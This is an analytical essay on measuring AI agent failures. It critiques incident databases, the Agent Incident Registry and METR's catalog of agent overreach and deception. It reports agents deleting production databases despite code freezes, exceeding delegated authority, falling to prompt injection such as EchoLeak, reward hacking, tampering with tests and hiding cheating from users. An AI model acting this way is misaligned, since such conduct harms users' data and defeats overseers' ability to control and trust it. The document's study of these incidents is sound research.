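One way to count agent failures is to read the sources behind every record in a general database and keep the records that involve agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did something close to this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). They searched the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records, and identified 695 incidents. They wanted to classify how people's dealings with agents go wrong, and they warn readers not to treat the counts as frequencies. But they describe each step in enough detail to estimate how many relevant records the search missed and how many of the 695 incidents are not agent misbehavior.

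### The AIAAIC repository

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers controversies and broader issues as well as incidents. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reports that AIAAIC contains more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on over 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports.

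AIAAIC's current definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm. An earlier version, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), did not mention harm, so AIAAIC may have added older records under a looser rule.

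AIAAIC's definition covers only an incident that "becomes public", which is a problem for estimating base rates. If an agent deletes a folder and only the owner ever finds out, the deletion is an incident missing from the AIID, but it doesn't count as an incident under AIAAIC's definition.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues took a snapshot of AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AIID (1,505 records) on June 17, 2026. Many records involve an agent without mentioning one in the title, so the team searched in three ways. They extracted product names from AIAAIC's "system name" field, checked more than 400 by hand, and retrieved the incidents linked to the 98 products that met their definition of an agent. They also took every incident with an "agentic" tag and searched titles for "agent" and "bot".

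The three routes produced 979 records. Removing 29 duplicates between the collections left 950, 641 from AIAAIC and 309 from the AIID. Two of the researchers then checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 255. They excluded 135 because the subject was not a real agent (for example, a speculative system or a marketing claim), 52 because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm, and 68 because the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

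To test these exclusion rules, both researchers screened the same 50 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85, above McHugh's minimum of 0.60. If the 50 had the same mix of outcomes as the full set, this kappa means they agreed on about 47. They resolved their disagreements by discussion and divided the other 900 between them, so only one person screened each of those.

This is good evidence that two people can apply the inclusion rule the same way, at least to candidates like these, 73% of which qualified. Agreement is harder when few records qualify, as among the database records the search did not return.

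### What the search missed

Wang and colleagues also checked that remainder. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records that no search route had retrieved, applied the same criteria, and found 23 that should have been in the set. That is 8.2% of the sample. If the same share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 relevant records, and the fraction it found was:

**695 / (695 + 228) ≈ 0.75**

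The search therefore retrieved about three quarters of the relevant records, and a corrected total would be around 920. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 5.5% to 12%, which corresponds to 150 to 330 missed records, or a search that found 68% to 82% of the relevant ones. Each record the screeners misjudged among the 280 would also change the estimate by about 10 records. The team had removed duplicates from the 695, but the 228 may still include some.

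None of the 23 missed incidents needed a new category, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their taxonomy was complete. But the sample is small enough that, by the exact version of the rule of three, up to 12% of missed incidents could still need one.

Any study that searches a database by keyword could make the same correction by reading a few hundred of the records its search excluded. The correction covers only failures already in a database, so it can't be used to estimate how many were never recorded.

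### Twelve failure modes

The taxonomy has three stages, adapted from a widely used set of design guidelines for human–AI interaction. Within each stage, the researchers developed categories from the incidents by writing short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen cases, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. Two of them then independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, to measure agreement.

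The table gives the number of incidents with each failure mode at low and high autonomy, along with the kappa for that mode.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
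| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
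| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Attempts to stop the agent or bring in a human don't work | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| | No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent's behavior moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
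| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to other activities | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or skills | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

One incident can have several modes, so adding rows together counts some incidents more than once. The rows total 1,142, or about 1.6 modes per incident.

The kappas are high for judgments this subtle, but those for the rarer modes depend on few examples. "No effective repair" applies to only 6% of the incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain about eight such cases.

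### Two bands of autonomy

In the low-autonomy band, a person directs or shares the work and is involved in each contribution the agent makes. In the high-autonomy band, the agent makes decisions and acts on them, while the person delegates the task, approves proposals or watches. The coders chose the band based on the role people actually had when the failure happened. They put 453 incidents (65%) in the low band and 242 (35%) in the high band, with a kappa of 0.95.

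Agents also differ in whether they need approval, whether they run in the background, how long they persist and what they can affect. The researchers would have liked to code these properties too, but incident reports rarely describe them consistently enough. As a result, the high band includes both agents whose users approve a plan in advance, and so have a chance to prevent a deletion, and agents whose users see only a summary afterward.

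Wang and colleagues list five things that neither collection records:

- the level of autonomy at which the agent ran
- the number of actions between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm

The AIID does have a field for harmed parties, and CSET's coders recorded autonomy for some older incidents. Recording the number of actions since the last human input would be especially useful for a base rate, because it would show how much unsupervised work came before each failure. A developer could compare that with the length of runs in which nothing went wrong.

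Even with only two bands, some differences are large. Of the 60 incidents in which nobody could intervene in time, 54 were at high autonomy. In one, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. By contrast, 49 of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependency were at low autonomy. However, the incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and those at high autonomy are mostly from the later years, so the differences between bands may partly be differences between old and new products.

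### How many of the 695 are agent misbehavior

Wang and colleagues define an agent as an AI system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons about them with some degree of autonomy, and acts toward goals specified by a user. They deliberately kept the definition broad to include low-autonomy cases as a baseline. It covers chatbots and voice assistants, so the 695 cases include Microsoft's Bing chatbot declaring its love for a journalist, ChatGPT inventing Guardian articles, and an Alexa speaker playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty apartment. These are real failures, but nobody had delegated a long task to any of these systems.

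The 242 high-autonomy incidents are closer to what most people mean by agent failures, but they still range from the 2016 death of a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot to attacks, such as one in which someone used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent transfer about $106,200 in cryptocurrency.

The category closest to misbehavior is boundary violation, which has 91 incidents at high autonomy. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without permission. Another relevant category, overextension of delegated authority, has 28 incidents at high autonomy. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

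These two modes cover between 91 and 119 high-autonomy incidents, or 13% to 17% of the 695, depending on how many incidents have both labels. That is only a rough guide to the amount of misbehavior, because a careful count would leave out any attacks and add cases that appear only under other modes. For example, Wang and colleagues use the Replit agent's deletion of a company database as an example of insufficient control, because the agent ignored an explicit freeze on changes.

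Excluding every chatbot incident at the start would also remove some clear agent failures. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page and its related entries show two incidents in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted users' data, one involving a home directory and the other a production database. The database lists "chatbots" among the systems implicated in both.

### Capture–recapture

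Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents whose titles contained the word "agent" to see whether one collection would have been enough. Only 6 appeared in both, so there were 30 different incidents, and either collection alone would have missed at least a third of them.

A method called capture–recapture can use the same figures to estimate how many incidents both collections missed. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what fraction of a second catch has marks. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by the political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to use it for underreported events. The human rights group HRDAG (2015) explains how to apply it to lists of homicide victims.

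For two lists with n₁ and n₂ entries, of which m are on both, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53**

AIAAIC contained 6 of the AIID's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If it also contained 37.5% of all such incidents, its 20 incidents would imply a total of about 53. The two collections together contained 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. With only 6 matches, the estimate is fragile. One fewer match would raise the total to 64, and one more would lower it to about 46.

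The figure of 53 is not a reliable count of the agent failures that happened, even within this narrow class. HRDAG gives two standard assumptions for the method: the lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other, and every event has the same chance of being recorded. Neither assumption holds here, because both collections rely heavily on news reports. A widely covered failure is likely to be in both, while an obscure one is likely to be in neither.

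Suppose agents caused 1,000 failures, of which 50 reached the news, and the two collections independently picked up 20 and 16 of those 50. On average, 6.4 failures would be in both, and the formula would give a total of about 50, which is close to the number that reached the news but misses the other 950. In practice, editors also tend to choose the same prominent stories, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low even for failures in the news.

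Other errors push the estimate up. Two records of the same event may not look like a match, particularly if the collections group events differently or only one uses "agent" in the title. AIAAIC, for example, calls Kiro an "AI coding bot" in its title for that case. AIAAIC also accepts controversies that the AIID would reject, so some of its records could never have had a match.

The larger set of 979 records shows how much this can matter. Only 29 were duplicates, so the same formula estimates more than 7,000 candidates in total. By that estimate, the two collections contain about one in eight of the relevant public cases, compared with more than half when estimated from the sample with "agent" in the title. These estimates differ too much for either to be trustworthy.

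Undisclosed events are a more basic problem, because the overlap between public lists cannot reveal them. In one AIID record, an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server during an evaluation. The database lists OpenAI as the harmed party, so outsiders would probably never have learned of the event without disclosure. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to report such problems when no law requires it. The missing cases also probably differ from the recorded ones, because media-based databases lean toward large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) confirms.

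Capture–recapture would be more useful if one of the lists did not come from the news. Suppose an agent developer's help desk logged 200 wrongful deletions, and 2 of them were also in AIAAIC. That would suggest AIAAIC captures about 1% of such events, so its count for that agent could be multiplied by 100 to estimate the total. With only two matches, the true factor could be several times larger or smaller. The estimate would probably still be too low, because people who complain to a help desk are also more likely to talk to a journalist.

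## The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers only events that involve agents or similar autonomous systems, whereas Wang and colleagues had to pick agent failures out of general databases. Its 487 records describe events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061. The registry's website compares these numbers to CVE, the system that gives people in computer security a common name for each software flaw.

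AIR also separates failures caused by attackers from unprovoked ones, and actual harm from harm that a researcher showed to be possible. These distinctions make agent misbehavior much easier to find than in the AIID or the OECD monitor. AIR still doesn't give a rate, and even the percentages within the registry depend heavily on who published what.

### Who made it

Divyanshu Kumar and four colleagues at the software company Anaconda describe the registry in *The Agent Incident Registry*. The registry's website belongs to Enkrypt AI, an AI security company that Anaconda bought in August 2026 (Anaconda, 2026). Enkrypt's co-founder and chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, co-wrote the paper.

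Anaconda sells products that protect agents, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. This gives the company a reason to find many failures. The team planned a correction process independent of its employer, but the process was not yet running when they froze the data. But they tell readers not to use the registry to rank vendors or estimate risk, even though rankings and risk estimates would probably help most in selling security software.

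### What gets in

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers events in which an autonomous system acted, was the target of an attack or exposure specific to AI, or produced output that a person acted on, as well as tests of an agent's security. The system can be generative AI or a physical machine such as a self-driving car. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tools, delegated authority or retrieval of outside documents. AIR leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and most cases in which someone merely talks a chatbot into saying something forbidden.

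The team searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. Each record needs at least one source that the team retrieved, with a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team quarantined 52 leads without a retrievable source and excluded them from every statistic. It has high confidence in 457 of the 487 records and medium confidence in the other 30 because they rest on secondary reports. A quotation proves only that a source made the claim, so AIR, like the AIID, can contain false allegations.

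The search produced 602 candidates, many of them duplicates. Software proposed matches based on shared identifiers, sources or quotations, on vendor and date, and on similar titles, and a curator reviewed each one. Merging removed 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. The team kept a list of these decisions so that others can check them. As with the AIID and AIAAIC, an analyst can't use the duplicates to estimate the number of undisclosed events, because the 17 kinds of sources overlap and are not random samples.

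### What one record covers

AIR counts records, each of which can represent a single event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. Several articles about one event produce one record, as does a campaign that uses hundreds of malicious files. The number of victims doesn't affect the count either, so a record in which researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people without their consent counts the same as one based on more than 30,000 downloads.

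AIR normally puts a vulnerability and its later use by attackers in one record. It creates separate records only if the later event has its own source and requires a separate judgment about whether anyone was harmed. For example, if a researcher publishes a flaw in an email assistant and a company reports six months later that thieves used it to steal documents, AIR would have one record without realized harm and another with it. If the theft were never discovered, AIR would have only the first record.

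These rules are clearer than those of many collections, and they prevent a widely reported failure from being counted several times. But they also give a flaw that nobody exploited the same weight as a campaign against thousands of people, so a percentage of AIR's records is not a percentage of victims, agents or runs.

### Who acted, how it surfaced and whether anyone was harmed

AIR codes these three questions in separate fields. The field for who acted records whether the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or someone only elicited a response (2). An agent that fetches a web page without anyone choosing to fetch it counts as having acted, even if an attacker tricked it.

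Another field gives the way the event surfaced, which the paper calls the disclosure class:

- **In the wild:** someone observed a real attack, or an attempt at one.
- **Safety failure:** something went wrong without an attacker triggering it.
- **Responsible disclosure:** a researcher or vendor reported a vulnerability in a released product.
- **Research demonstration:** researchers showed that an attack or failure was possible.

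The realized-harm field is true only if a real party suffered a real consequence. In principle it is independent of the disclosure class, because an attack in the wild can fail, a safety failure can be a near miss, and a researcher's test can hurt a bystander.

Two events from the summer of 2025 show how the fields work. In July, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. In June, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data through a flaw they called EchoLeak.

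| Field | Replit | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent | The agent |
| How it surfaced | Safety failure | Responsible disclosure |
| What triggered it | The agent's own action, with no attacker | Instructions hidden in an email |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Assistant |
| Type of system | Coding agent | Enterprise assistant |
| Realized harm | Yes | No |

*The Agent Incident Registry* states the codings for autonomy and harm, and the other codings follow from its rules. The least certain coding is how the Copilot flaw became known, because researchers demonstrated the attack and Microsoft also disclosed and fixed the flaw.

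The autonomy label depends on what the agent did during the incident, not on how the vendor advertised it. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous because it ran several destructive commands without approval for each one, but within a task that Lemkin had given it. Copilot retrieved the malicious email while answering a user's request and had no continuing task of its own. The label "fully autonomous" applies to systems such as a bot that kept choosing and publishing posts with no person checking them.

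According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the Copilot flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, also lists its exploitation as "none". AIR therefore codes no realized harm, although the title of a paper about the flaw calls it a "real-world" exploit. This coding is sensible for a count of harms, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the flaw was.

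The Replit coding is more debatable. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Fortune reports that he then recovered it manually. The label is defensible because losing access to his data for a time and having to work to recover it was a consequence. But a company that lost its database permanently would get the same label. AIR has a field for whether an outcome was reversible, but the team can't use it because too few sources include that information.

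*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covers the same deletion. It groups five news reports under one number, so both collections count the event once. The AIID's labels from the MIT taxonomy identify the AI as the cause, the outcome as unintentional, and the problem as a lack of capability or robustness. AIR's "safety failure" label adds that no attacker triggered the event. To count as agent misbehavior, the event must also involve an agent exceeding its authorization. AIR has a field for authority, but the sources seldom give enough information to fill it in.

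The registry's labels from OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, are a partial substitute. The "rogue agents" label covers harmful or deceptive behavior outside an agent's intended function or authorized scope. It also covers agents that attackers operate, so an analyst would have to combine it with "safety failure" to find misbehavior.

### The 38% figure

Realized harm appears in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. The breakdown by disclosure class suggests that this share is not the chance that an agent incident harms someone.

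| How the event surfaced | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Attacks in the wild and safety failures nearly always caused harm, while vulnerabilities and demonstrations almost never did. Only 28 records depart from this pattern. The overall share of records that caused harm, 38%, is far from the share in any of the four classes and depends mostly on how many records each class contributes.

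The table below shows what would happen if one or more classes changed in size while the share of harmful events within each class stayed the same.

| Change to the registry | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| Twice as many responsible disclosures | 686 | 186 | 27% |
| Twice as many safety failures | 579 | 271 | 47% |
| No responsible disclosures or demonstrations | 202 | 179 | 89% |

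If security researchers published twice as many vulnerabilities, the share of harmful records would fall from 38% to 27%, which might look like progress even if agents were hurting as many people as before. If vendors discouraged researchers from publishing, the share would rise and agents would seem more dangerous. Trends have the same problem, because each year's share depends on that year's mix of disclosures, attacks and failures. The data for 2026 also stop in early September.

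The pattern within each class also depends partly on how the class is defined. A responsible disclosure is usually a flaw that someone found before criminals did, so we should expect little harm. A safety failure usually becomes public because someone suffered from it. Owners have much less reason to post about an agent that nearly deletes a database. Only 5 of the 92 safety failures caused no harm, which is a sign of how few near misses reach the public. It doesn't show that 95% of agents' unprovoked failures are harmful.

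### The main population

The team's main results cover a narrower set of 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. This set excludes cases where the AI was only a target or a person acted on its advice, as well as physical systems that don't use generative AI. Realized harm occurred in 81 of the 336 records (24%). Adding the excluded physical systems raises the share to 33% (124 of 380), and adding the target and advice cases instead raises it to 32% (140 of 441).

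This population contains 38 records of safety failures, 34 of them with realized harm. These records are the closest AIR comes to a count of agent misbehavior as defined here. They make up about 8% of the registry and 41% of its 92 safety failures. Of the other 54 failures, 44 involved physical systems without generative AI, and in 10 the agent was not the one that acted. Wang and colleagues' set is much larger, at 91 to 119 cases, partly because their categories can include attacks and they did not limit themselves to generative AI.

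A standard 95% interval for the 24% share runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. Many are not, because one website can supply dozens of them. To allow for this, the team grouped the records by the website of their first source, drew groups at random 10,000 times, and recalculated the share each time. The interval widened to 15–38%, which still covers only uncertainty within the collection.

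The largest source is embracethered.com, the site of the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main population, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, about half the total, but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. Excluding all ten raises the share to 40% (67 of 166).

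The Agent Incident Registry's website carries the warning that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked," and one month of Rehberger's work shows how much influence a single person can have. In August 2025, Rehberger was publishing one report a day on flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) puts the project's total at over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. If 24 of them are in the main population, that month's work alone lowered the share of harmful records from 26% to 24%. It also added records for the vendors whose products Rehberger chose to test.

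### Autonomy

Within the main population, the share of records with realized harm is much higher for more autonomous systems. The last column shows how many records in each group surfaced as attacks in the wild or as safety failures, the two classes in which harm is common.

| Autonomy | Records | With realized harm | In the wild or safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
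| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The two columns of percentages are almost the same. Records about assistants mostly come from researchers who found a flaw, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems come from real attacks and failures. Autonomy and disclosure class therefore vary together, and the data can't separate their effects.

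To adjust for this, *The Agent Incident Registry* uses its full set of 487 records to calculate what share each group would have if all four had the same mix of disclosure classes. The adjusted shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so the steep rise disappears. But the copilot figure is very unreliable because it rests on only one or two records in the classes that matter most.

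Autonomy may still add risk. A person who must approve each command has a chance to stop a bad one, so approval probably prevents some failures. The registry may miss these cases, because a deletion that the user refused seldom becomes news. Testing the effect of approval would require comparable agents doing similar work with and without it, and a count of all their runs.

### The comparison with InjecAgent

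The team built AIR mainly to check whether safety tests cover the ways agents fail in practice. They tried this on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Its 1,054 test cases pair each of 17 tools an agent might use with each of 62 attacks.

AIR sorts events into 12 types of system, called attack surfaces. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). Matching cases to types takes some interpretation, because the benchmark runs every case in the same generic test program. Classified by that program alone, all the cases would fall under one type, agent frameworks.

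The more important gap is that InjecAgent tests only failures caused by an attacker, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a database, as Replit's did. AIR's 92 safety failures include destructive commands, unrequested posts and physical systems going out of control. The team suggests testing for these by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its options for recovery, without adding malicious content.

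This criticism is only partly fair to InjecAgent, which was designed to test one type of attack. It applies more strongly to a company that uses such a benchmark as its only evidence of safety. However, the registry's counts can't determine how much testing each kind of failure deserves. If 92 records are safety failures and 199 are responsible disclosures, that doesn't make vulnerabilities about twice as important as safety failures.

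### How reliable the labels are

One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves. The team therefore reports no kappa or other measure of agreement, and any figure calculated from this review would probably have been too high.

The website says a rule engine classifies each record before a curator reviews the result. The paper instead says the curator assigns the initial labels, and it mentions rules mainly for the OWASP labels and some derived categories. If the website describes the normal procedure, even the curator may have started from a suggested label.

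The team marks 113 records in which it is debatable who acted. Excluding them barely changes the share of realized harm among cases where the agent acted (32% instead of 33%). Assigning them all in whichever way lowers or raises that share most gives a range of 27% to 42%. This check is useful but covers only one field and only the doubts the curator noticed. Having two people independently code the same 100 or 200 records would give a better idea of the error in every field.

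Many fields are also empty. We can't tell from the sources what happened with safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. We therefore can't compare agents that could delete a production database with agents that could only read it. The registry also doesn't record the source's language or the country of the event, so nobody can measure how much searching in English skews the collection.

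### Why there is no failure rate

AIR samples public disclosures instead of runs, so it can't show how often incidents occur per run. Dividing its record count by an estimate of worldwide runs wouldn't give that rate, because some records are vulnerabilities rather than events in a run. The Copilot flaw, for example, existed whether or not anyone sent a malicious email. Even if an analyst counted only the 38 safety failures in the main population, the share of such failures that become public would still be unknown.

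People publish cases in which a safeguard failed and seldom those in which it worked, so a widely used safeguard could appear in many failure records simply because it is widely used. *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore rules out using these records to estimate how well safeguards work, as well as how common failures are. It cites aviation's voluntary reporting system as a precedent for this caution.

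The website suggests slightly more ambitious uses, such as measuring trends or checking a claim like "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" (goal hijack means that an attacker redirects the agent). Researchers can search the registry to check this claim for the disclosed incidents it records, but not for incidents in general. The website also lists insurers among the intended users, but says that AIR does not provide base rates. Insurers could use it to learn what kinds of losses to ask about, but would need other data to set prices.

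The registry is most useful as a source of specific cases. A company about to give an agent access to its database can look up earlier deletions and check whether its permissions and backups would have prevented the same data loss. A researcher can turn the Replit case into a test by giving an agent a coding task, declaring a freeze, returning empty results to its queries, and seeing whether it runs a destructive command. Repeating the test 1,000 times with varied tasks and databases would give a rate with a known denominator, but only under the test's conditions.

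## Collections that classify what the agent did

The Agent Incident Registry records harm in a separate field, but it includes few unprovoked failures that caused no loss. Two other collections define an incident by what the agent did, whether or not harm followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, maintains a catalog of 44 cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project with open code, has gathered 3,607 complaints from users. Both contain harmless misbehavior that a database of harms would miss, but neither can supply a base rate. METR kept only the most interesting cases from its own tests, and nobody knows how many sessions the users' complaints came from.

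### METR's catalog

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. As part of the evidence, METR collected cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

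METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 such cases in June 2026. METR adds cases as it finds them, but the total was still 44 in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. METR's *Updates* announces no new edition up to November 5, although METR (2026) is a separate investigation of that attack.

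The catalog includes only deliberate acts by agents, so its scope is narrower than the definition of agent misbehavior used here. It excludes accidents, however much damage they cause. Claude's deletion of William Baude's syllabus, for example, would qualify only if Claude knew it was deleting files it should have left alone.

METR scores each incident on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a test environment or getting around a safeguard. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user, erasing evidence or choosing a method because it was less likely to attract attention.

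Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, so the model was probably grading some of its own behavior. Regrading the incidents with another company's model would show whether Opus 4.7 was lenient.

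The tiers don't account for damage. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter's account of METR's report, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". This hurt nobody and involved little overreach, but its deception score could be high because a slightly wide interval is hard to recognize as a lie. An agent that openly deleted a company's database would get a low deception score despite the damage.

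METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an incident in which the agent did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalog. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or chosen not to report far more severe incidents.

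### How METR chose the cases

METR drew 18 incidents from its own capability evaluations and 24 from public documents. Companies that took part in the risk report shared the other 2 anonymously.

METR used a language-model agent to search for public incidents and included every one that a document described in enough detail. Of these 24 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about its new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Those 21 cases make up nearly half the catalog, probably because Anthropic publishes so much. Their share isn't evidence that Claude misbehaves more than other models.

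METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behavior, which is sensible because someone who keeps adjusting a scenario can often get a model to misbehave. The remaining tests still differ from ordinary work. They include many hard tasks, and METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions when tasks were hard.

METR's selection of cases from its own tests is a bigger problem for estimating a frequency. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and there were probably other attempts that failed. After a quick review, it kept the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting, and these may not resemble the ones it left out.

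Suppose a tester finds 100 cheating solutions, 14 of which also involve deception (invented figures). The tester finds deception more interesting, so publishes 12 of those 14 and only 6 of the other 86. Deception then appears in 67% of the published cases but only 14% of all the cheating. For the same reason, METR's 25 cases out of 44 don't show that 57% of overreaching agents also deceive their users.

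METR has published rates for some of its tests, and they vary widely. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes a much higher figure from the same METR report. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to "reward hack", meaning to score well by a method the task's designers didn't intend, in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode. MirrorCode is a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The two rates cover different tasks, and the 80% includes attempts that failed, whereas the 16% covers only runs that appeared to succeed.

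The wording of a task can also change the rate. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which the model reward hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. An analyst could not calculate these rates from a list of interesting cases.

The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. A complete log would remove the selection problem, and if it included the number of runs, researchers could also calculate base rates.

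### The user-report corpus

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 user-reported incidents, which it describes as "Reports, not verified events." The project collects posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and a language model labels each report using fourteen categories of misbehavior.

The published numbers exclude posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, mainly for licensing reasons. They also exclude reports where the model's confidence was below 0.9. The project gives counts for thirteen categories, but the grouping in the table's first column is not the project's own.

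| Kind | Category | Share | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going too far | Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| | Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| | Unauthorized access | 6.6% | 237 |
| | Excessive exploration | 2.3% | 84 |
| | Unauthorized communication | 2.0% | 73 |
| | Credential misuse | 1.4% | 49 |
| Gaming a test or measure | Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| | Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| | Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |
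| Everything else | Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| | Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| | Self-modification | 0.7% | 24 |
| | Hidden backdoors | 0.4% | 15 |

One report can have several labels. A report of an agent deleting a folder without asking, for example, could be labeled both destructive and overeager. The table contains 4,902 labels for 3,607 reports, or about 1.4 per report.

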